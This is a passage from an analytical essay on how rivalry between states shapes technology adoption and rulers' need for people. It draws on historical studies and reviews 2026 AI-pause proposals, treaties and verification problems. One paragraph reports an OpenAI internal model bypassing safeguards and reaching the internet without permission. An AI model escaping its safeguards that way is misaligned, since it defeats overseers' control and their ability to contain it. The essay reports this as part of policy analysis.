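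Evaluating a proposal to end competition requires knowing what happens when power becomes more concentrated. The first two rows of the table give Milner and Solstad's results. The other rows extend their estimate that growth falls by about 0.34 percentage points for every 0.01 rise in the index.

| Concentration index | Yearly growth in use per person | Time for use to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (one standard deviation below average) | 5.6% | 12 years |
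| 0.28 (average) | 4.26% | 16 years |
| 0.32 (one standard deviation above average) | 2.9% | 24 years |
| 0.42 (highest on record) | About zero | Never |
| 1 (one state has everything) | A fall of nearly a fifth | Never |

When power was unusually concentrated, adoption continued at about two thirds of its average rate. Adoption that would have doubled in 16 years took 24 years to double, which is a useful delay for anyone who wants time to prepare.

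The last two rows are much less believable. The index jumped after major wars, and according to Milner and Solstad's online appendix, adoption in the five years after each world war was 2.4 percentage points a year faster than the other factors would predict. So the estimate of zero growth at the highest concentration is probably too low. The bottom row implies that a world state would scrap nearly a fifth of its machines every year, which is absurd. All the data come from a world with several powerful states, so we can't extend a straight line from them to a world with only one.

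The data also measure how fast states acquired machines, not how fast they handed decisions over to them. Tractors replaced many farm workers, but each tractor still needed a driver, and railways created jobs for thousands of guards and signalmen. A country could therefore adopt all twenty technologies and still depend on its people. AI could spread at the same speed and have a very different effect on how much states need their people.

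### Reasons to adopt technology without a rival

Milner and Solstad explain their result with a formal model in which a government decides how strongly to support a new technology.

1. Established firms expect to lose from the technology, so they offer the government money or political support to block it. Consumers expect to gain and offer support for allowing it.
2. The government chooses a level of support, *s*, between 0 and 1. At low levels, it actively obstructs the technology.
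3. With probability *p*, the country gets into a dispute with another state. The strength of that state is random, and *γ* measures how widely strength varies among states.
4. If the two states are very unequal, the weaker one backs down, and slightly better technology would have changed nothing. If they are closely matched, both escalate, and better technology can decide the outcome.

Technology is therefore worth more to the government when disputes are likely and states are evenly matched. The ratio *p*/*γ* captures both conditions. The government chooses the *s* that maximises

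3*V*(*s*) + *g*<sub>f</sub>(*s*) + *g*<sub>c</sub>(*s*)

*V* is the expected result of disputes. It counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all care about it. The other two terms are the firms' loss and the consumers' gain from the technology itself.

If disputes never happen, *V* is zero, and the government weighs only the consumers' gain against the firms' loss. It supports the technology if the gain is large enough. So even in a model built to show the importance of rivalry, a state with no rivals would still adopt many technologies. The main difference is that it would be more willing to protect whoever stood to lose from them.

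A world government could be better for people whose work AI threatens, since it could grant their demands more easily than a government that feared its neighbours. But these workers would need something to offer in return, and once AI had replaced them, AI's owners could offer much more.

Milner and Solstad suggest that concentrated power could also slow adoption because a few powerful states can more easily agree to keep a technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. When there are many powers, at least one usually has a reason to sell the technology. They think this matters most for cutting-edge and military technology, which might include the most capable AI.

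### Which came first?

Faster adoption of technology could also change the distribution of power. If several countries industrialise quickly, they catch up with the leader and power becomes less concentrated. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argues that technological change and the distribution of power affect each other.

Milner and Solstad checked for this in several ways. They used a *Granger test*, which shows which of two changes tends to come earlier. Past changes in concentration helped to predict later adoption, beyond what past adoption already predicted, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. A third factor could still cause both. Milner and Solstad also recalculated the index for each country without that country's own resources, so that its tractors and steelworks could not affect its score. In another check, they left out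 steel and energy, which partly measure technology. The result hardly changed in either case. They accept that technology and the distribution of power probably affect each other in the long run.

They illustrate this pressure with Sweden's first railways. By 1853, the Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and attempts to build them with private money had failed. Opponents warned that trains might spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Sweden was not involved, but its politicians worried about how the war would affect the balance of power in Europe. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon approved large public investments. By the early 1870s, railways took up almost 15% of government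 revenue.

Swedes had known about the military uses of railways for years, so a new discovery can't explain the decision. But railways also cut the cost of freight by more than half, so Sweden would very likely have built them eventually even if Europe had stayed at peace. The war probably determined when Sweden built them and who paid.

The 90,000 observations provide weaker statistical evidence than their number might suggest. The world has only one level of concentration each year, so for this question there are effectively 188 observations, and neighbouring years are very similar. When Milner and Solstad compared whole years and also controlled for how many important technologies people had recently invented, the estimated effect was less than a third as large as without any controls, but still larger than chance would easily explain.

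The index may also be a poor measure of competition. There were more wars and armed disputes when concentration was low, but the number of states has grown over time, and more states can have more disputes without being more hostile. In the online appendix, concentration explains only about 1% of the variation in the *share* of states that entered a dispute. During the Cold War, two heavily armed blocs competed for more than forty years, yet adoption was 1.8 percentage points a year slower than the other factors would predict. Two dominant AI powers might likewise compete fiercely in a world that the index would classify as fairly concentrated.

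### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Averages across many countries can't show whether a ruler with weak rivals could hold back a particular technology. The best-known case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868.

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and within a few decades armies were using thousands of them. After the Tokugawa family defeated its last major rivals in 1615, the shoguns restricted gun-making to a few licensed centres, and guards on the roads to the capital watched for guns coming in. Foreign states posed little threat for the next two centuries. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized the story as proof that a society can abandon a powerful weapon. In Perrin's account, Japan went back to swords until American warships arrived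 in 1853.

Historians of Japan have objected that the country never gave up guns. Regional lords kept arsenals, and schools continued to teach gunnery. David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them to keep wild boar and other animals off their crops. The shoguns controlled who could own a gun and for what purpose, but did not try to eliminate guns. A simpler explanation than deliberate restraint for the lack of progress in gun design is that there was hardly any fighting after the 1630s.

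Without strong rivals, Japan had no urgent need for better guns, and its matchlocks changed little while European armies adopted better weapons. This ended soon after foreign powers threatened the country. Even before that, the shoguns had some rivals within Japan. The lords of Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains under the shoguns' rule, bought modern Western weapons in the 1860s and helped overthrow the shogunate.

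The shoguns' gun restrictions are a poor guide to what a single controller would do with AI. Guns in other people's hands threatened the shoguns, so they had a selfish reason to restrict them. AI that watches the population and obeys every order would strengthen a ruler, giving him a selfish reason to adopt it. He might well license other people's use of AI and keep his own, as the shoguns did with guns.

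### Schools for soldiers, schools for obedience

Mass schooling is a good test of whether rivalry between states makes rulers invest in people, because it was expensive and many governments introduced it before most people could vote.

*Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) studied European countries over about 150 years and a larger set of countries after the Second World War. It found that countries invested more in education when they faced military threats, and that democracies tended to invest less than other states but responded more strongly to such threats. The link between threats and education fits Duvenaud's argument that schooling made soldiers and workers more effective. If these patterns are causal and continue to hold, a peaceful world republic would have less reason to invest in schools than a threatened democracy does today.

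The published paper says only that education is "associated with" military threats. Governments that expect a war may also strengthen the state in other ways, and schooling might be part of a general expansion with several causes.

Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, argues instead that rulers often expanded primary schools because they feared their own people. Advocates of schooling claimed that it would teach children to respect authority and accept their place in society. Other members of the elite thought schooling would cost too much, until a violent uprising changed their minds.

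To test this, Paglayan collected primary-school enrolment rates for 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. Of these, 23 had a civil war that she could study. She compared enrolment before and after each war with enrolment in countries that had not yet had one. In the 12 countries that had a non-democratic government during the war, average enrolment rose from 20% of children before the war to 32% within twenty years of its end. Paglayan estimates that the wars accounted for 11.2 percentage points of this rise. Banking crises had no such effect, which suggests that crises in general do not raise enrolment.

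She names several weaknesses in this evidence. Something else may have changed in these countries at about the same time as the wars. Enrolment depends on whether parents send their children to school, as well as on whether the state provides schools. And twelve wars is a small sample for a general conclusion.

Some cases support her account. In Chile, the government expanded schooling after the civil war of 1859, mainly in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan argues that the aim was to teach obedience, not to win the rebels over with a benefit. Frederick II of Prussia, whose school system other countries copied, wanted village children to learn enough religion and morals that they would not steal or murder. He worried that if they learned too much, they would rush to the cities to become clerks.

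Paglayan also finds exceptions to the theory of military rivalry. Prussia made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, at the end of the Seven Years War, but Frederick had approved similar plans in 1754, before the war began. The historian James Melton attributes Frederick's interest in schooling to peasant rebellions. France passed its main school law of 1833 in peacetime. In Latin America, wars between states made up only a quarter of all wars between 1810 and 1900.

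The two explanations are compatible. Paglayan accepts that military rivalry mattered in nineteenth-century Europe, and a king could want both better soldiers and more obedient peasants. But the explanations have different implications for a world without rival states. A single controller would have no neighbours to compete with, so it would lose that reason to build schools, but it would still have the motive of preventing revolt as long as people could still revolt.

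Paglayan's account also shows that a ruler can spend heavily on people without wanting them to have more influence. She does not claim that the schools made people obedient, and literacy may well have helped some of them to organise. Still, a government could point to well-funded schools as evidence that it served the population while using those schools to discourage dissent.

People have sometimes gained schools because they already had power. According to Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of a later book by Paglayan, almost all white men in the United States could already vote when public schooling spread in the 1830s. The country never introduced a national curriculum, and its Civil War did not lead to the kind of state school-building that followed internal conflicts elsewhere. Southern states did set up school systems after the war, under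 pressure from African Americans who had just gained the vote.

Besides weakening the military motive for schooling, AI could make rulers less reliant on schools to prevent revolt. They turned to schooling partly because force was unreliable. Paglayan notes that an uprising could show rulers that their troops had trouble reaching rebellious regions, or that the police might join the rebels. The surveillance and armed drones that Drago and Laine describe would reduce both problems. A ruler who still wanted obedient citizens could use AI to persuade them directly, which might be cheaper than twelve years of school and would work on adults too.

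### Oil and rulers who do not need taxpayers

Rentier states come closest to a world in which rulers can do without most people's work. If dependence on taxpayers makes governments answer to them, governments with a lot of oil money should be less democratic. An influential 2001 analysis of 113 states between 1971 and 1997, by the political scientist Michael Ross, found this pattern.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) argued that such studies had confused cause and effect. A badly governed country may attract little other industry, which makes oil a larger share of its economy. Countries also differ in history and culture in ways that are hard to measure. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data that sometimes went back to 1800. They found no sign that oil wealth made countries less democratic. Of 53 countries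 that relied on natural resources, they judged that at most eight might have suffered politically from doing so.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Oil had no clear effect on democracy before the 1970s, but it has had a strong one since about 1980. They point out that most of the long dataset contains little information about oil's effect. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year until Mexico did in 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

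They attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few large Western companies controlled most of the oil trade and kept most of the profits. In the 1970s, governments in developing countries took over the companies' local operations or forced the companies to accept worse terms, just as oil prices rose sharply. Rulers could then use oil revenue to cut taxes and reward supporters.

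Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. When Andersen and Ross counted countries as oil producers only if they produced at least $500 of oil per person, the other countries had become democratic five times as often. They also criticise Haber and Menaldo for checking whether oil states became more democratic over time without comparing them with other states. Most of the world was becoming more democratic, and the oil states were falling behind.

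This seems to be the better reading of the data, though it doesn't prove that oil was the cause. In one of their comparisons, Andersen and Ross follow eleven countries that were already significant producers in 1960, six of which are on the Persian Gulf. Anything else that kept that region authoritarian after 1980 would look like an effect of oil. The analysis is also about whether autocracies become democratic. An established democracy that came to depend on AI revenue might keep its institutions, as Norway did with oil.

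If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a lot who collects the profits from AI. In their data, oil did little political damage while foreign companies kept most of the money, and much more once governments received it. Merging all AI developers into one state project would give the government the profits from AI directly. A private monopoly might not, unless the government taxed it heavily or took it over. But a private owner that rich could have so much influence over the government that it would make little difference which of them collected the profits.

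Oil states have also had many rivals. Iran and Iraq fought each other from 1980 to 1988 and sent huge numbers of conscripts to the front. Neither became a democracy during the war, and their governments' need for soldiers did not give people much say in how they were ruled. Two countries are too few to settle whether competition between states gives people political power.

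## Agreements to limit competition, and what they would leave in place

The historical data cover states that competed more or less fiercely, but not states that agreed to stop competing. In 2026, AI companies and governments made or proposed several agreements to restrain competition over AI. Nearly all would affect the companies that build the most capable systems, but would still let the banks and ministries that use AI replace people with it.

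### Pauses while rivals kept going

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition among developers explains this change well, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead.

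But later that year, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work while they had close rivals. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed safeguards and reached the internet without permission. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next flagship model, the long and expensive first stage of building it, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay.

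According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the announcement, Amodei called these six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The commentary adds that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

The pauses show that a developer can hold back for weeks and stay in business, but not that it could do so for years or that it acted against its commercial interest. A model that escapes its safeguards could cost a company more than a short delay would. Anthropic could also afford to wait because it had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

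A developer can postpone its next model and keep delegating work to its current one. Anthropic's delay barely changed how much work its AI does. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued, and Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems.

### What the proposals would restrict

On 12 September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei (2026) had argued that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Leading developers had also privately discussed setting up a joint safety body, according to *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026).

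Competitors who agree to hold back a product look much like a cartel, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Amodei accepts that governments may have to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety (NDTV Profit, *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*).

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law that would bind every frontier developer in the United States. According to the summary in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed testers would examine new models, and regulators could block their release, training or internal use. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. Amodei rejects a complete halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first.

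His most specific proposal is a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If dangerous capabilities are still six generations of models away, as he supposes, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay them by 12 weeks in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days would delay them by roughly 12 to 18 months.

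OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Business Standard, they argue that even AI designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people can't understand its decisions. This worry would apply to a single developer as much as to several. But they also value competition between companies, which they think gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They want common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones.

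If an agreement limits how capable AI can be relative to people, and people lose skills by relying on AI, the gap will widen even if the AI stays the same. To stay within the limit, a society would have to maintain people's skills as well as restrain AI.

Governments have asked for less. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. A company could keep all these commitments and still replace all its workers with AI.

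Four days before the accord, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such talks could lead to an agreement but restrict nothing by themselves.

Campaigners want much more. Team Human, a movement that Hiscott and Hendrycks also describe, demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, had already drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would:

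- ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, well below what the leading models of 2025 needed;
- keep track of AI chips and monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, a powerful type of AI chip;
- prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

People could continue to use existing AI that is safe.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) includes gradual disempowerment among the problems that arms control could address. It cites an earlier recommendation to ban the use of autonomous weapons that operate independently of people.

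The table compares what each measure would do if everyone complied with it:

| Measure | Competition among developers | Competition among firms that use AI | Dependence on people | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic | Continues, with one developer slower for a few weeks | Continues | No effect | Continues with current models |
| Amodei's proposed law | Continues at a slower pace in the United States | Continues | No direct effect | Slows the handover of AI research to new models |
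| OpenAI's proposed limit | Continues up to the limit | Continues | Lasts only if the limit leaves work that people do better | Continues, but people can check more of it |
| White House Accord | Continues | Continues | No effect | Continues, with auditors inside the developers |
| US–China dialogue | Continues | Continues | No effect | No effect |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | Ends for more capable AI | Continues with existing AI | Lasts wherever existing AI can't replace people | Continues with existing AI |
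| Ban on independent weapons | Continues | Continues | Armies still need some people | People keep some military decisions |

Under every agreement in the table, firms that use AI would still compete. The haulage firm that automated its dismissals because a competitor had done so would still have that reason, although its software would improve more slowly under the draft treaty. Pressures that don't depend on competition, such as convenience and lower costs, would also remain.

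The draft treaty could still do much to preserve people's leverage if it came early, because a freeze would maintain whatever need states still had for human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If the freeze came late, governments could keep using the AI that had already replaced these people.

The ban on autonomous weapons comes closest to giving rulers a lasting reason to need people, but a ruler might satisfy it with very few. If one loyal operator could approve the actions of a thousand drones, the ruler could comply with the ban and still not need most soldiers. To keep soldiers politically important, states would also have to agree on how many people must take part.

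An agreement aimed directly at gradual disempowerment might require states to keep human judges and police, or enough trained staff to run essential services without AI. States may be reluctant to accept such rules, which would impose visible costs at home to prevent a slow loss of human influence.

### What inspectors can measure

Enforcement is easiest when inspectors have something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Experts developed equipment that could tell their warheads apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

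Fujimoto and Benz list further differences between nuclear weapons and AI, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments developed nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large facilities, whereas people can make progress on AI in small laboratories and computing clusters. AI may also change considerably during negotiations. Even nuclear agreements that inspectors could verify have not always lasted. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

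The draft treaty on superintelligence relies on controlling chips because inspectors can count them. Its limits on research are harder to enforce because people can develop ideas without a data centre. Limits on delegating decisions to AI would be even harder to enforce. An inspector could count the staff in a tax office but could hardly tell whether they read each file before signing it. Robodebt's manual step would have passed an inspection that only checked for a human reviewer. Agreements can therefore limit the development of AI more easily than the habits that would make people lose influence even without competition.

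The more a member of an agreement can gain by cheating, the stricter the monitoring or the larger the penalty has to be. In the invented example of ten firms, a member gained 10 by secretly breaking the agreement. If the penalty is 40, members can't expect to gain from cheating as long as inspectors catch at least one case in four. If more capable AI raises the gain to 30, inspectors have to catch three in four, or the penalty has to triple. This assumes that cheating doesn't make a member too powerful to punish. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei also sees secret cheating as a problem for any agreement with authoritarian governments.

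Monitoring on that scale might require AI, for instance to search records of chip sales, electricity use and communications between researchers. Like the engineers in the water office, the inspectors would then rely on a system they could not fully check. A government that controlled this system could also use it to watch journalists or opponents.

The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam made a similar objection to Amodei's proposed law, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects established developers to write the rules and keep newcomers out. As the co-founder of an AI company, he has an interest in lighter rules, but that doesn't make the objection less serious.

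Legislators could limit this danger by dividing the regulator's powers. One body might set the rules, another inspect companies, and a court hear appeals. Amodei would let outside evaluators publish their findings independently, with some limits on confidential information, and a law could extend the same openness to the regulator. But the evaluators' freedom would be least secure if a single controller governed the whole world, because it could dismiss them without losing anything to a rival.

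States could also enforce limits themselves, without having to trust a world regulator. Fujimoto and Benz describe *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter one another from trying to dominate AI by threatening to sabotage any such attempt. But the states would remain armed rivals, so they would still have a military reason to replace people with AI, up to the point where sabotage became likely.

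### Policing competitors for good

Duvenaud doubts that people can suppress competition for long. He told Wiblin that competition is "probably going to win at the top level", and put the chance of a stable dominant power with mostly bad values at 5% or 10%. He was much more worried about runaway competition, his main reason for estimating a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100. These are personal guesses, and he described himself as an amateur in the social sciences they depend on.

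One reason to share his doubts is that a coordinated world would have to keep policing the competitors within it. Companies, armies and criminal groups would all have something to gain from forbidden AI, and the number able to build it would probably grow. Suppose that better methods halve the calculations needed for a given capability every year. After ten years, a group would need only about a thousandth as many. Inspectors who began by watching a few dozen data centres might end up having to watch thousands of ordinary businesses, and to keep doing so indefinitely. (The rate of halving is invented, and the ban on research in the draft treaty is meant to slow it.)

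Even an agreement that eventually failed could have been worth making. Amodei argues for slowing down because people need time to deal with risks, and this applies to gradual disempowerment too. Courts took about four years to end Robodebt and about twenty to expose the faults in Horizon. If a department replaced its AI every few months, an inquiry might report on a system that no longer existed. Slower change would give people a chance to notice what a system was doing, and to object while the state still needed them.

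By that standard, a wait of 60 to 90 days is very short. Developers could test a new model for dangerous abilities in that time, but nobody could learn how ten years of relying on it would affect a tax office.

Extra time could also make matters worse. While developers paused, ministries could keep installing existing AI, and experienced staff would keep retiring. After a five-year freeze on new models, fewer people might be able to do the work without AI than before. The benefit therefore depends on how people use the time. NDTV Profit lists Amodei's priorities for that time as operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing. These would improve AI systems and the way companies run them, but they wouldn't train officials to work without AI.

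### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

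Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew something about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new protections against AI risks, and once assuming that those bodies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy.

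One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people handing key decisions to AI, losing the ability to shape their own lives, or becoming mentally enfeebled. Of the experts, 127 said they had relevant knowledge of this risk. Their average estimate of the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 was between 5% and 10% with pragmatic efforts. Without such efforts, it was not among the five risks they judged most severe, which had average chances of catastrophe from 12.8% to 21.5%. The experts expected pragmatic efforts to reduce the severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale.

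Without new protections, experts put the chance of catastrophe from a race between developers or states at 16.6%, and from the centralisation of power at 18%. With pragmatic efforts, their estimates fell to 7% for racing and 11% for centralisation. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks with higher ratings have more room to fall, but this can't explain the difference here, because centralisation started with the higher rating. The experts seem to have thought that ordinary policy could do more about racing than about the concentration of power, which fits the pattern in the proposals of 2026.

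These figures are rough. Only 68 experts said they knew about competition and only 80 about the centralisation of power, and each estimate without new protections has a plausible range of about ten percentage points or more. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described pragmatic efforts only briefly, so some experts may have imagined a treaty and others a few safety tests. They also warn that people with a special interest in AI risk may give higher estimates than skilled forecasters would.

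The study is also poorly suited to measuring a slow process. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture catastrophic security failures than gradual social and economic change. People could lose much of their influence by 2030 without any of the listed catastrophes happening. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, so an event could also qualify as catastrophic without bringing humanity anywhere near absolute disempowerment.
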